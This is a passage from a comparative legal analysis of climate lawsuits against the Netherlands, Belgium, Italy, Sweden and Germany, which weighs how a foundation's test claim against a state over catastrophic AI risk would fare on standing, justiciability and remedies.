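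An appeal would normally have put the orders on hold. But the district court had made them enforceable immediately, reasoning that the state only had to keep obligations it had already accepted, according to another ministry note on Officiële bekendmakingen. The state therefore asked the appeal court to suspend the order on emission targets, but not the order on adaptation. It argued that the parties had never debated aviation and shipping before the district court. Van Veldhoven promised that the government would meanwhile carry out the judgment. By late July it was not doing so, according to an investigation by the broadcaster NOS reported in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (Quell, 2026).

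On 24 November 2026, the Hague Court of Appeal rejected most of the state's request to pause the Bonaire judgment. It removed aviation and shipping from the order because the district court should not have included them without a claim from Greenpeace (Nieuws.nl, *Hof*, 2026). Everything else stays in force during the appeal, and the binding targets are still due by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). On 4 December, the government wrote to parliament about the appeal court's ruling and the next steps in the appeal (1848.nl, *Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026). The appeal judges had not yet decided whether the judgment itself was right.

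Their view of the UN conference decisions will matter a good deal for the test claim. Climate conferences have produced figures and deadlines, but the state still denies that a court can turn them into obligations. Declarations from international AI summits are much vaguer. If the state wins this point, AI claimants could hardly use those declarations to show what Articles 2 and 8 require. Even if Greenpeace wins it, a court might not make an order on AI enforceable during an appeal, because the state could plausibly argue that it had never accepted an obligation to prevent loss of control. The framework from *KlimaSeniorinnen* would not help directly, since the Strasbourg court designed it for climate change.

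### Plans to restrict public-interest suits

Some Dutch politicians think it is too easy for campaign groups to sue the state. In the 2022–23 session, the lower house adopted a motion by Chris Stoffer, of the small Calvinist party SGP, asking the government to look into stricter representativeness rules for organisations with idealistic aims. The discontent has persisted since the Bonaire judgment. In February 2026 the climate minister received written questions about Greenpeace "protecting" Bonaire (quotation marks in the original). Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) answered them in May.

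The WAMCA required an evaluation after five years, and the government had researchers do it in two parts. The first report, sent to parliament in June 2025, compared how countries let interest groups bring public-interest suits, with particular attention to representativeness. The second, on how the act had worked in practice, followed on 19 November, with Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) as its covering letter. *Five years on*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the evaluation as a call for more efficiency and clarity. The cabinet sent parliament its response to both reports on 12 October 2026, in 1848.nl's *Kabinetsreactie op het evaluatieonderzoek van de Wet afwikkeling massaschade in collectieve actie* (2026). This letter does not change the law, and a new admissibility condition would need an act of parliament, so a foundation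 that sued in December 2026 would still face the rules of 2020.

A stricter test of representativeness would require a campaign group to prove that a substantial part of the public supports it, for example through its members or regular donors. Greenpeace, which has hundreds of thousands of supporters in the Netherlands, would probably pass, but a young AI foundation might not. Environmental groups could also fall back on the Aarhus Convention and, in climate cases, on the special position that *KlimaSeniorinnen* gives associations, while AI groups have neither. Parliament could therefore have more freedom to shut out an AI foundation than to shut out the climate groups that prompted the reform.

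### Plans to let judges apply the constitution

Other politicians want to give Dutch judges more power by relaxing the ban in Article 120 on testing statutes against the constitution. In 2002 Femke Halsema, then a GreenLeft member of parliament, proposed letting every judge test statutes against a list of constitutional rights. Both houses approved the bill at first reading, but it lapsed in 2018 because the lower house had not dealt with the second reading. That same year a state commission under Johan Remkes recommended a constitutional court. The government in 2022 preferred to let all judges test statutes, but only against classic rights such as privacy and free speech. The 2024 coalition promised a constitutional court instead, but it collapsed in June 2025 before parliament had approved anything.

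Amending the Dutch constitution takes two readings with an election in between, and the second reading needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. No amendment of Article 120 was waiting for its second reading when the Dutch elected a new lower house in October 2025, so the article's ban will last at least until after the next election.

Lifting it would give an AI claimant limited help. The Dutch constitution has no general right to life. It protects physical integrity and requires the authorities to keep the country habitable and promote public health, but a reform limited to classic rights would not cover those last two duties. Reviewing statutes also helps mainly when there is an objectionable statute. In the test claim, the claimants argue that the existing rules do too little, and they can already rely on the ECHR for that.

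A constitutional court could even slow the test claim down, if civil judges had to send it constitutional questions and wait for the answers. A reform like the one proposed in 2012 by Joost Taverne, a member of parliament for the liberal VVD, would be much worse for claimants. His bill, which did not become law, would have stopped judges from testing statutes against treaties. AI claimants could then no longer have asked a court to set aside a Dutch statute that conflicted with the ECHR.

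### Which of the test claim's claimants would get in

The foundation would ask the court to use the lighter regime, and ought to succeed because it seeks a declaration and an order but no damages. This would exempt it from the rules on funding and governance. Those rules could cause difficulty because groups concerned with AI risk often depend on a few wealthy donors, many of them foreign, and the state might argue that the donors were running the case. Since the judge can decline to use the lighter regime, a careful foundation would appoint a supervisory board and publish its accounts anyway.

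It would also need to word its articles of association carefully. In the 2021 Shell case, the development charity ActionAid sued alongside Milieudefensie, but the district court ruled that ActionAid could not sue because it worked mainly for people in developing countries and did not serve Dutch residents enough. The judges also thought that the interests of everyone in the world differed too much to combine in one case, while those of Dutch residents were similar enough. Many AI safety groups aim to protect all of humanity. A foundation with that aim should add the inhabitants of the Netherlands to its articles and sue only for them.

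The Netherlands already has some possible claimants. The Existential Risk Observatory, based in Amsterdam, informs the public about risks of human extinction. PauseAI, which began in Utrecht in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems. Either could show a court a record of relevant work. Dutch courts sometimes admit a foundation set up for a single case, but such a foundation has more to explain.

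The foundation could easily consult the state by writing to the responsible ministers, saying which protection it considers inadequate and asking for talks. It should describe everything it intends to claim, and then claim all of it, given what happened to aviation and shipping in the Bonaire case.

The three-month wait after registration is unusually risky for an AI group because people concerned about AI disagree about which harms matter most. A larger organisation that cares mostly about privacy or discrimination might file a rival claim. If the court found that the claims concerned the same events, it could appoint that organisation as exclusive representative. The foundation would remain a party, but the other organisation would lead the case and might give little attention to loss of control. The practical solution is to agree on a joint claim beforehand.

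The three residents would almost certainly fail for the same reasons as the eight islanders. To succeed, they would need an injury of their own, such as harm suffered because an escaped AI agent had disabled their hospital. They might still have a reason to join the suit, even if they expected to lose. Applicants must use the national courts before they can complain in Strasbourg, and the foundation may not qualify as a victim there. If no Strasbourg complaint is planned, the residents would be more useful as evidence of support for the foundation than as claimants.

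That support is the weak point of a group with few Dutch followers, and courts have disagreed about what counts. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court refused to hear a case brought by The Privacy Collective, a foundation suing the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking. About 75,000 people had clicked a button on its website to show support, but the judges did not accept the clicks as proof that the foundation was representative. The appeal court disagreed in 2024 and let the case continue. The full requirements applied because The Privacy Collective was claiming damages. An AI foundation under the lighter regime could probably manage with less, for instance a few thousand named supporters, statements from Dutch scientists and the backing of some established organisations. A foreign group with only a postal address in the Netherlands and no following there would have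 serious difficulty, and would do better to fund a Dutch organisation's suit than to bring its own.

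## Tort suits against the state in Belgium, Italy and Sweden

After its win, Urgenda set up the Climate Litigation Network to advise campaigners who wanted to bring similar suits elsewhere (Rodríguez-Garavito, *Climate Change on Trial*, 2025). Campaigners in Belgium, Italy and Sweden sued in the ordinary civil courts, as Urgenda had, and relied on general liability law, the ECHR or both. The Belgian campaigners won a court order. A judge in Rome refused to hear the Italian case, and the Swedish campaigners lost their first case but have since started another.

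### Belgium: Klimaatzaak

In 2015 an association called Klimaatzaak ("climate case") and a group of citizens sued the Belgian federal government and the country's three regions, Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels. The number of citizens eventually grew to about 58,000. Roger Cox, one of Urgenda's lawyers, was involved. *Climate litigation, separation of powers and federalism à la belge* (Slautsky, 2024) describes a slow start. The parties first argued about the language of the case, until the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, decided in favour of French in 2018. An attempt to add 82 trees as parties also failed because trees have no legal personality in Belgium.

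The claimants combined the two legal grounds that had succeeded in turn in the Netherlands, arguing that the governments were liable for fault under Articles 1382 and 1383 of the Civil Code then in force and had breached Articles 2 and 8 ECHR. Fault liability requires a fault, harm and a causal link between them. A public body is at fault if it breaks a legal rule or fails to act prudently.

The ECHR argument was less secure in Belgium than in the Netherlands. Belgian courts, like Dutch ones, apply a treaty provision only if it has direct effect, and earlier rulings of the Court of Cassation suggested that the ECHR's positive obligations were too imprecise to have it. A suit over inaction rests entirely on positive obligations, so those rulings could have ended the case. The Brussels Court of Appeal thought the distinction between positive and negative obligations too simple. It held that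 a judge can enforce at least the minimum that the authorities must do, according to the best available science, to avoid endangering people's lives and gravely disrupting their private and family life.

The claimants established standing fairly easily. Article 17 of the Judicial Code requires an interest in the claim, which must normally be personal and direct. In 2021 the Brussels court of first instance granted standing to both the citizens and the association, reasoning that a person who is harmed has a personal interest even if other Belgians suffer the same harm. The Court of Appeal agreed that the claimants had standing and read Article 17 broadly in light of the Aarhus Convention. According to Freshfields' *The Farmer Case*, another Belgian court relied on this reading in March 2026, when it admitted a farmer's climate claim against an oil company.

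The claimants also had to show harm, which Urgenda did not have to do to get an order. The Court of Appeal accepted three kinds of harm to the citizens: anxiety about the climate, the lost chance of avoiding future damage, and the shrinking amount of carbon the world can still emit. For the association, it accepted damage to the interests the association defends. The judges found a causal link even though Belgium could not stop climate change alone.

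The first-instance court had found the governments at fault in 2021 but refused to order any emissions cut, because it thought the separation of powers left the pace of reductions to politicians. On 30 November 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed this refusal and ordered the federal government, Flanders and Brussels to jointly cut emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, by whatever means they chose. The order did not cover Wallonia, because the region had met its 2020 target and had put the 55% cut into draft legislation.

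The claimants had asked for 81%, or at least 61%. The judges chose a lower figure because they believed they could impose only the bare minimum. They used scenarios with a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5 degrees, although a safer calculation was available, and did not increase Belgium's share to reflect its past emissions. Klimaatzaak also wanted a penalty of €1 million a month. Belga News Agency's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy* reports that the court postponed its decision on the penalty until it had the emissions figures for 2022 to 2024.

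Both courts found the same breach, but the 2021 and 2023 outcomes differed because the courts disagreed on justiciability, specifically whether a judge may set a target for a government. Critics say the Court of Appeal took a political choice away from voters, and the court did write that there was "no longer any need to arbitrate with other interests" such as economic growth. Slautsky is more sympathetic, arguing that elected politicians are structurally bad at handling global, long-term dangers and that courts can partly correct for this. That argument would help a claimant in an AI risk case. But Slautsky also suspects that the political consensus the judges relied on was "more apparent than real", and there is even less consensus on AI.

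Flanders appealed to the Court of Cassation in April 2024, but the federal government did not join the appeal. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The order remains in force during the appeal because an appeal in cassation does not normally suspend a Belgian civil judgment. The Court of Cassation could still return to its older view of positive obligations. It could also decide that tort law does not allow orders to prevent future harm, which Belgian lawyers disagreed about at the time.

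For now, a court in Brussels would probably hear the test claim. Since 2019, Article 17 has also let associations sue to protect human rights found in the constitution or in treaties that bind Belgium, so the foundation would not need the Aarhus Convention. The association must have a specific purpose, actively pursue it and sue in line with it. The three residents would have a better chance than in The Hague, where a judge would probably dismiss their claims as superfluous. They would still need to show harm, and a judge who did not share their anxiety about AI might not consider it sufficient.

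The foundation would find it harder to get an order than a hearing. Belgium's new liability rules, in force since January 2025, expressly allow judges to issue orders to prevent harm. But the provision appears to require the breach, or threatened breach, of a legal rule that prescribes specific conduct, so general carelessness might not be enough. The foundation could rely on the ECHR instead, but, as in The Hague, it would have no agreed minimum to hold the state to. A Belgian court might then declare the state at fault without telling it what to do, as the first-instance judges did in 2021.

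### Italy: Giudizio Universale

In June 2021, 24 associations, 162 adults and 17 children sued the Italian state in the civil court of Rome, according to L'Indipendente's *Clima, il Tribunale di Roma ha bocciato la prima causa* (2024). Their campaign, led by the environmental group A Sud, was called Giudizio Universale ("Last Judgment"). They relied on the Civil Code's general tort article and, in the alternative, on a custodian's liability for things in its care, arguing that the state was custodian of the climate. They asked the court to order a 92% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030.

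On 26 February 2024 the court declared the suit inadmissible for absolute lack of jurisdiction, meaning that no Italian court can decide the matter. It held that the claimants were asking it to review how and when the state should cut emissions, which parliament and the government have to decide by weighing many interests. It also found that the claimants had no individual right to a particular climate policy that a civil judge could protect. Any objections to the national energy and climate plan should have gone to the administrative courts.

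The suit failed on justiciability, although the court called it jurisdiction. The legal scholar Giabardo discusses the ruling alongside *Juliana* and the American political question doctrine. One problem with the court's reasoning is that whether a right exists and whether the state has violated it are normally questions about the merits. The judge treated the absence of a right as a reason not to hear the case, and so dismissed it without deciding what Articles 2 and 8 ECHR require. Six weeks later, the Strasbourg court held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Article 8 obliges states to protect people from climate change.

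The claimants served their appeal on the prime minister's office on 24 September 2024. In Sud's *Sintesi Atto di Citazione in Appello* (2024), they complain that the Rome court put the state beyond judicial review and broke with courts elsewhere in Europe. By early December 2026, no appeal ruling had been reported.

They have since received some help from a case against the oil company ENI. In 2023 Greenpeace Italy, the campaign group ReCommon and twelve residents sued ENI and two of its shareholders (the economy ministry and a state-controlled investment bank) in Rome for damage from climate change. The defendants argued that this case, too, was about public policy. The claimants asked the Court of Cassation to settle the dispute over jurisdiction before the trial judge ruled, as Italian procedure allows. On 21 July 2025 the court held that the ordinary civil courts could hear the case.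 The trial judge must now examine the harm that ENI allegedly helped to cause, as L'Indipendente's *Italia, sentenza storica* (2025) reports.

The ENI ruling shows that an Italian judge cannot refuse a case merely because it concerns climate change and the claimants' legal theory is new. It does not overturn the ruling in Giudizio Universale, because a judge can hold ENI liable without telling parliament what to do, and the claimants sued the ministry for its conduct as a shareholder rather than its failure to regulate. Bruno (2025), in *Contenzioso climatico italiano e sistema delle fonti*, goes further, basing the state's own liability on the constitution's article on public officials who violate rights, a Civil Code article on the sources of obligations, and Article 8 ECHR. The appeal judges could adopt a similar argument, but the ENI ruling does not oblige them to.

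The foundation's test claim would probably fail in Rome in the same way as Giudizio Universale. The state's position might be stronger this time, because Italy passed an AI statute in September 2025 that provides for a national AI strategy. The government could argue that parliament has already weighed safety against innovation, and that anyone who objects to the strategy should go to an administrative court. An administrative claim might not succeed either, because Italian administrative courts cannot review acts that the government adopts in exercising political power.

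The foundation could copy the claimants in the ENI case and ask the Court of Cassation to rule on jurisdiction at the start. This would save years of argument in the lower courts, but a loss at the Court of Cassation would make it very hard for anyone else in Italy to bring such a suit.

### Sweden: Aurora

In November 2022 Anton Foley, a member of the youth-led climate group Aurora, sued the Swedish state in a class action that about 300 other young people joined, including Greta Thunberg. Foley relied mainly on the ECHR, which is part of Swedish law, and asked for a declaration that the state was violating the group's rights by not taking a list of climate measures. If the court refused, he wanted it to order the state to take such measures. The district court in Nacka asked the Supreme Court whether a Swedish court could hear the case.

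On 19 February 2025, the Swedish Supreme Court ruled in *Decision Ö 7177-23* (2025) that it could not declare that the state had unlawfully failed to take the listed climate measures, or grant the alternative demand for an order to take them. It rejected the order because, the majority reasoned, a climate target or measure may require new legislation, and deciding on one is not "administration of justice", the task that the constitution gives to courts. Even if no new law were necessary, the choice would belong to politicians. The court rejected the declaration for a similar reason, since it would amount to telling the state to take the measures.

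In addition, none of the class members had shown that they met the threshold for individuals in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Strasbourg court had set that threshold very high for complaints about climate policy, requiring individuals to face a particularly serious risk and urgently need individual protection. It had set an easier test for associations that represent affected people. Foley argued that a class action should count as an association's suit, but the judges disagreed because a Swedish court hearing a class action must decide whether each member has suffered a violation.

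The suit therefore failed on two grounds, because Foley's request was not justiciable and Foley lacked standing. The court would still allow a sufficiently representative association to seek a declaration that the state has violated people's rights under Article 8 by doing too little about climate change. A court must not specify in the declaration what the state should have done, and parliament and the government may decide how to respond. One judge, Dag Mattsson, dissented and would have barred these suits too, reasoning that even a declaration requires a court to assess national climate policy.

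In April 2025 the claimants tried to use this opening by asking the district court to let the Aurora association take over their existing case, but they withdrew the request in June after the state objected, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Anton Foley and others v Sweden (Aurora Case)*. Aurora announced a new suit on 6 February 2026, according to AFP's *Climate activist group files second lawsuit against Sweden* (2026). This time the association is the claimant and seeks only a declaration.

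The state accepts that the court can hear the new case, because an association is bringing it, but denies that it violated anyone's rights. It argues that Sweden has historically met its ambitious climate targets and that the recent rise in emissions is not in itself a breach of the ECHR (Kindbom, 2026, *JK i Auroramålet*). The parties met for a preparatory hearing in Stockholm on 21 September 2026, but the court had not set a trial date. An appeal court has ordered Aurora to pay the state's costs from the first case (Colliander, 2026, *Unika klimatmålet mot staten når nu tingsrätten*). Aurora has appealed against this too, but a small AI foundation that sued and lost could also be ordered to pay the state's costs.

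The test claim would almost certainly fail in Sweden as it stands. The claimants would have to drop the request for an order and seek a declaration that the state violated their rights, rather than one that its rules are inadequate. They should not rely on the right to life alone, because the Supreme Court left open the possibility of a claim under Article 8. The three residents would fail to meet the threshold for individual claimants, as Foley's group did.

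Even a foundation that made all these changes would face a more basic obstacle, because Swedish law does not normally let one party sue over another's rights without a statute that allows it. The Supreme Court let climate associations sue only because the Strasbourg court required it. It added that although Swedish law should elsewhere exceed the ECHR's requirements "with a certain margin", it should not do so in this area. The Strasbourg court has never said that associations must be able to sue over AI, and until it does, a Swedish judge has little reason to let one do so.

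### What the method needs from the national legal system

The Dutch method requires a civil court that will hear a claim against the state when no other court can. In Italy, the Rome court concluded that some disputes fall outside every court's jurisdiction, and a better-drafted tort claim would not have changed that.

It also helps if judges can apply the ECHR themselves, even against a statute, as the Dutch constitution requires. A 1971 Court of Cassation ruling on a tax on imported dairy products gave Belgian judges much the same power without a constitutional article. Italian judges must refer a statute that conflicts with the ECHR to the Constitutional Court, which would delay a foundation's suit but not end it. Swedish judges apply the ECHR as national law, but a treaty that parliament has not incorporated carries less legal weight, and Mattsson objected to using international climate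 agreements to decide what the ECHR requires. The same objection would apply to the Council of Europe's AI convention, unless parliament incorporated it.

A general right for associations to sue is more important for AI than it was for climate change. The Dutch provision lets associations sue on any subject, and the Belgian one lets them sue over any human right. In Sweden, climate groups depend on an exception that the European Court of Human Rights made for them, which may not cover AI groups.

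The Dutch Supreme Court distinguished between ordering the state to achieve a result and dictating a law. No statute contains this distinction, so foreign judges are free to accept or reject it. The Brussels Court of Appeal accepted it and set a percentage by which emissions had to fall. The Swedish Supreme Court did not accept it, because it saw an order to adopt a target as a political decision, even if the state could choose how to meet the target.

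## Neubauer and the German constitutional complaint

Judges in Rome and Stockholm refused to tell politicians what to do about the climate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe has less reason to refuse, because part of its job is to tell parliament when its laws fall short of the constitution. Anyone can file a constitutional complaint with the court, and the complainants in *Neubauer*, most of them young, used one to successfully challenge part of the country's climate statute. Getting the court to accept a complaint is difficult, especially when the complaint is that parliament has failed to pass a law.

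### What a complainant has to show

The constitutional complaint is based on Article 94 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution (Article 93 until a reform at the end of 2024). Sections 90 to 93d of the *Act on the Federal Constitutional Court* contain most of the procedure, which is similar to South Korea's. Filing is free, although the court can charge up to €2,600 for an abusive complaint. A complainant needs a lawyer only for an oral hearing, which the court seldom holds. Lübbe-Wolff, a former judge of the court, points out that people need a lawyer in a second-instance administrative court but can go to the Constitutional Court without one.

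The law or omission must affect the complainant personally, presently and directly. "Personally" means that complainants must rely on their own rights. "Presently" usually rules out possible future harm. "Directly" means that the statute itself must affect them, without a further official decision. Someone who objects to a new police power normally has to wait until the police use it. In *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, Kurz and Eickstädt (2026) interviewed Franziska Görlitz of the GFF, a Berlin group that brings test cases, about an exception. People can challenge a secret surveillance power at once if they are fairly likely to be among its targets, because they might never learn that the police had used it. AI claimants could similarly argue that nobody should have to wait for a loss of control, because a complaint might then come too late to help anyone.

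Complainants must also exhaust other remedies. For a federal statute there are usually none, since no ordinary court can strike one down. But the court has also developed a wider rule, called subsidiarity, which requires complainants to first try anything else that might reasonably help, such as asking an administrative court what the existing law requires. In a 2025 refusal order (*Nichtannahmebeschluss*), three judges of the constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) rejected a complaint against the government's climate programme of October 2023 because the complainants should have gone to the administrative courts. The court can waive the exhaustion requirement if a complaint is of general importance or if waiting would cause serious and unavoidable harm.

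The complaint must state its reasons in writing and in German. The complainant has to identify the right and the act or omission at issue, address the court's earlier rulings, and explain why a violation is at least possible. Many complaints fail because they don't meet these requirements.

Complainants have one month to challenge a court judgment and one year to challenge a statute, counted from its entry into force. They often use most of the year. On 30 November 2026, the environmental group BUND announced a complaint against an act on capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Jendrischik (2026) reports in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz* that the act had been in force since 28 November 2025.

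There is no deadline for challenging a complete omission by the legislature while the omission continues. The court does not generally let complainants avoid the time limit by calling a gap in an old statute an omission. Once the legislature has regulated a matter, they must challenge what it enacted within the one-year limit. There is some room to challenge a law that was adequate when parliament passed it but has since become inadequate. In a 1981 ruling on aircraft noise, the court recognised that the legislature may have to improve such a law. A paper by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, includes this duty among the limits on the legislature's freedom in climate policy. The duty could be even more useful for AI, where a statute can go out of date within a year or two.

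### The three-judge chambers

The court has two senates of eight judges, but a chamber of three judges decides most complaints. If the three agree, they can refuse a complaint without giving reasons, and the complainant cannot appeal. The court must accept a complaint that raises a constitutional question of fundamental importance, or one that it needs to hear to enforce the complainant's rights, but the chamber decides whether either condition applies. A chamber can also uphold a complaint if the answer is obvious from earlier rulings, but only a senate can declare a statute unconstitutional.

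Kurz and Eickstädt report that the Federal Constitutional Court received 4,722 complaints in 2025 and accepted only a small share of them. *Germany's Federal Constitutional Court*, an article on deutschland.de, reports that fewer than 2% of the 250,000 complaints filed between 1951 and 2024 succeeded. *Jahresbilanz 2025*, the annual report of Bavaria's constitutional court (the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof), gives that court's long-term success rate as about 2.31% and describes the federal rate as similar.

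These figures probably understate the chances of a well-funded test case, because most complainants are contesting an ordinary court judgment against them and many write their complaints without a lawyer. Still, AI claimants could spend a year preparing a complaint and get a one-sentence reply.

### Who got in, and who did not

BUND, a second association and eleven individuals filed the first of the four *Neubauer* complaints in 2018, arguing that the state was failing to act. Germany had no general climate statute at the time. The Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 then required Germany to cut emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and set the annual emissions allowed in each sector of the economy. Three more complaints followed, one each from ten German children and adolescents, nine mostly young people including the activist Luisa Neubauer, and fifteen people in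 Bangladesh and Nepal.

The federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, argued that the complaints were inadmissible. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court admitted the complaints of all the individuals, but not all of their arguments. It held that a statute can violate rights before any harm occurs, at least if it starts a course of events that nobody can later correct. Warming is largely irreversible, so a complaint might be futile if the complainants waited until they felt the consequences.

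Although climate change affects everybody, the court held that a complaint is not an *actio popularis* merely because very many people could have brought it. Complainants need to be affected themselves, but not "in some particular manner that differentiates them from all other persons". The judges contrasted this with the rule for people who challenge EU legislation in the EU's own courts, a test that a group of families had failed in the 2019 climate case *Carvalho*. The complainants could not, and did not, claim to represent future generations, because unborn people have no fundamental rights that anyone can assert for them.

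The court admitted the complaints of the residents of Bangladesh and Nepal because it could not rule out from the start that Germany had a positive obligation to protect people abroad from climate change. But they could not complain about restrictions that Germany might impose after 2030, since those would not apply to them.

The two associations, which had called themselves "advocates of nature", failed. They had relied on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. Judges can apply Article 20a, but it gives nobody an individual right. The judges noted that lawmakers had decided in 1994 against adding a right to environmental protection to the constitution, and that no rule allowed associations to complain on nature's behalf. In The Hague, by contrast, the foundation led the case and the judges dismissed the individuals as superfluous.

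### Why it helped to have a statute with figures

Once the Climate Change Act existed, the court no longer accepted the complaint that the state had failed to act, so the complainants had to challenge the Act instead. This helped them, because the Act's annual emission amounts let them calculate how much of Germany's remaining carbon budget the country would use by 2030 and how little would be left afterwards. The court found that they had shown this "in extensive detail". They did worse where they had no such calculation. For example, some of them objected to a provision on transferring unused emission allowances to other EU countries, but the court did not examine it because they had not explained how a transfer would make climate policy less effective overall.

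The court held that the Act violated the freedoms of the complainants living in Germany, because it allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the cuts needed afterwards could restrict almost every part of their lives. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to regulate the reductions after 2030.

The complainants lost on the argument closest to the test claim, that the state had failed in its positive obligation to protect life and health under Article 2(2). The court finds a violation of this obligation only if protective measures are entirely lacking, are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or fall significantly short of the goal. Some complainants also claimed a right to a minimum ecological standard of living. The court replied that other fundamental rights already require protection from environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions",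 a phrase from its 2010 decision on the CERN collider. But Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law, so the court saw no sign that the state had failed to avert such a threat. This suggests that a government can answer a complaint about catastrophic AI risk with fairly modest legislation.

### The triage complaint

A complaint against pure inaction did succeed nine months later. In 2020, as hospitals prepared for a shortage of intensive care beds during the pandemic, nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses complained that Germany had no statute on triage, the choice of which patients to treat when equipment is short. They feared that doctors would pass them over, assuming they were less likely to survive. The court refused an interim order that summer, but on 16 December 2021 the First Senate held that the legislature had violated the Basic Law's ban on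 disadvantaging people because of a disability, and told it to act without delay.

Three features of the case helped the complainants. They could not wait for a doctor to reject them, since they might die before reaching a judge. They could show a specific gap in protection, although Germany already had plenty of medical and anti-discrimination law. They also did not need a numerical target like the 25% in *Urgenda*, because the court required only effective protection and let the legislature choose the method, such as setting criteria for the decision, requiring a second doctor's opinion or improving training.

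In the disability discrimination case, the judges found that the legislature's usual leeway had narrowed to a duty to act because a particular group faced a risk to life and could not protect itself. AI claimants would like to use the same argument, but the ban on disability discrimination is much more specific than the right to life. Loss of control over AI threatens everyone, so the three residents would have no comparable equality right.

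The aftermath of the triage case also shows that winning a complaint may achieve little. Parliament passed a triage law in late 2022. Doctors challenged it, and in September 2025 the court struck it down because the federal parliament lacked the power to enact it. A German AI law that followed a successful complaint could face a similar problem under EU law.

### The software-flaw complaint

The decision of 8 June 2021 on unpatched software flaws is a closer but discouraging parallel to AI. Baden-Württemberg's police law allowed officers to secretly install software on a suspect's device to read their messages. They could do this through a flaw that the manufacturer did not know about. The complainants, supported by the GFF, argued that this gave the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which would leave everyone's devices open to criminals.

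The First Senate agreed that the state had a positive obligation to protect people, even though the risk came from unknown third parties and threatened almost everyone with a phone. Fundamental rights protect the confidentiality and integrity of people's computers, so the legislature must regulate how the authorities weigh the benefits of exploiting a software flaw against the danger of leaving it open.

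Even so, the judges rejected the complaint as inadmissible. The complainants had not explained why existing rules, including those on data protection and cybersecurity, failed to satisfy the obligation. They should also have asked the administrative courts to clarify what those rules required before going to the Constitutional Court. In effect, the court was asking them to survey the existing law in full and show a gap in it. This is reasonable in principle, since judges need to know what protection exists before they can call it inadequate, but it is a heavy burden when the relevant rules are new and nobody has yet interpreted them.

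### The refusals after Neubauer

In 2021 young people, supported by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, filed eleven complaints against German federal states. Some states had climate laws that the complainants thought too weak, and others had none. On 18 January 2022 a chamber refused all of them. It held that the freedom argument from *Neubauer* works only against a legislature that has allowed an identifiable total of emissions. The federal Act had done this, but the states had no carbon budgets of their own. Because a federal climate law existed, the judges also did not think the states had violated their positive obligations by doing little themselves.

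In December 2022, a chamber was equally strict with a complaint about the lack of a general motorway speed limit. The complainants had not shown that omitting this one measure would force drastic restrictions later.

Both refusals narrow the argument that won *Neubauer*. That argument needs a fixed budget and a law that allows too much of it to be used. An AI claimant could argue that lax rules today will force the state to impose harsh ones later, perhaps by shutting down data centres in an emergency. The claim is plausible, but there is no known quantity of AI development that the country can use up, and Article 20a, the source of the duty to stop warming, does not mention AI.

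### The climate complaints of 2024

In July 2024 parliament weakened the Climate Change Act, and campaigners responded with four new complaints. The largest, from Greenpeace and Germanwatch, has 54,584 co-complainants, according to Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024, updated July 2026). International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany* lists Luisa Neubauer and others from the 2021 case among them.

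The court is taking these complaints seriously. In July 2025 it invited the Sachverständigenrat für Umweltfragen, which advises the government on the environment, to comment on all four, according to the council's *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigenrats für Umweltfragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden*. The Expertenrat für Klimafragen (2025), a separate body of climate experts, submitted its own statement in November. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), the law firm acting for one group of complainants, filed a further submission, which Germanwatch published in March. By early December 2026, more than two years after the complaints arrived, no ruling had been reported.

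The position of associations could change. Greenpeace's *Zusammenfassung Verfassungsbeschwerde Verkehrssektor* argues that the Strasbourg court's ruling in *KlimaSeniorinnen* entitles Greenpeace and Germanwatch to sue on behalf of the many people whom climate change affects. If the Constitutional Court disagrees, the law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther intends to allege a violation of the right of access to a court in Article 6 ECHR, together with the Aarhus Convention. A win on either ground would be a significant departure from the 2021 ruling but, as in the Netherlands, neither would help an AI foundation much.

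BUND's complaint of November 2026 takes another approach. Jendrischik reports that Franziska Heß, one of the lawyers on the complaint, said the team wants to show for the first time how a retreat from phasing out fossil fuels concretely affects an individual's freedom. Seven individuals joined BUND in the complaint, including three Leipzig pupils aged twelve to fifteen. If the court accepts the association as a complainant this time, it will have to explain why, and that explanation will be worth close study by AI groups.

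### Why Deutsche Umwelthilfe can use the administrative courts

Deutsche Umwelthilfe has had more success against the German state in the administrative courts than most complainants have had in the Federal Constitutional Court. A person who sues in the administrative courts must normally allege a violation of their own rights. The Environmental Appeals Act exempts recognised environmental associations from this requirement, so they can challenge certain decisions, plans and programmes for breaching environmental law.

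The group also needs a legal duty that a judge can check. EU law created such a duty for air pollution by limiting nitrogen dioxide concentrations. When cities exceeded the limits, Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued over their clean-air plans, and in 2018 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the authorities could be required to ban older diesel cars. The Climate Change Act created another duty by setting annual emission limits for each sector and requiring an emergency programme when a sector exceeded its limit. On 30 November 2023 the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg ordered the federal government to adopt such programmes for transport and buildings. In May 2024, in another suit by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the same court ordered the government to improve its overall climate programme.

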